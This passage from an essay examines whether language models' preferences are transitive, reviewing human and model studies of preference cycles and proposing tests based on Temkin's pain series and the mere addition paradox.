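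In 2011 the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues questioned whether it shows even that. They pointed out that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if their ranking is transitive on every occasion, because the ranking may change between occasions. They reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. For three options, their test includes the limit of 200 per cent.

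These experiments are not a baseline for the language models, because the options were different. Wang and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so we cannot tell from their results whether the models are more transitive than people.

### Why cycles may be rare

A low cycle rate could mean that the options never involved comparative values. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form more than 20 million triples, and few are likely to resemble Temkin's cases. For example, there is no obvious reason why preferences among a kayak, a job at McDonald's and a rise in interest rates should form a cycle.

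Even a set of options designed to produce a cycle can have a very low cycle rate. Suppose somebody judges every pair of the 51 lives in the series from torture to mosquito bites. They prefer the mosquito bites to torture, but in every other pair they prefer the shorter, stronger pain. Only the triples that contain both torture and mosquito bites form cycles, and there are 49 of these among the 20,825 triples. The cycle rate is about 0.2 per cent, although this person accepts every judgment in Temkin's argument. If they instead preferred the milder pain whenever two lives were more than 25 steps apart, the rate would be 27 per cent. Because the rate depends heavily on where the standard changes, researchers should also look at which triples form cycles.

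Training on a transitive reward could also have removed cycles. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's choices before and after this stage of training, but Wang and colleagues had no access to the earlier versions of their models.

Or human writing may have contained few cycles for a model to learn. If Hanson is right that people's judgments are mostly transitive, with some mistakes, then a model that learned from human writing would have mostly transitive preferences even without a reward model. The present data do not distinguish between these explanations, and more than one could be true.

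Forced choices also hide preferential gaps, because an even split between "A" and "B" could mean either a tie or a gap. Researchers could help distinguish a tie from a gap by adding ten dollars to one option, which should settle the choice only if the options were tied.

### A test with varied menus

None of these studies gave a model Temkin's series of pains, or the three populations of the mere addition paradox presented in different menus, and nobody seems to have published such a test. Temkin's polls of people also asked only about pairs.

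To test the mere addition paradox, researchers could offer a model each of the three pairs and then all three populations, many times, in separate conversations and in every order. Suppose the model chose A, the small and happy population, over A+ in only 20 per cent of trials, but chose A in 60 per cent of trials once B was also available. No mixture of fixed rankings could produce this result. Any ranking that puts A first among the three also puts A above A+, so adding B could not increase A's share. But A's share should rise if the inequality in A+ counts against it only when B makes that inequality avoidable.

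In the test for the pains, strong support for each of the 51 judgments would not be enough to show intransitivity, because a mixture of transitive rankings can also produce such support, as in Eckersley's proposal. The researchers would have to look for three lives where the percentages preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first add up to more than 200.

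Researchers would also have to disguise the case in both tests. Most language models' training data probably include many discussions of Parfit's and Temkin's puzzles, and a model that recognized one might repeat a philosopher's answer.
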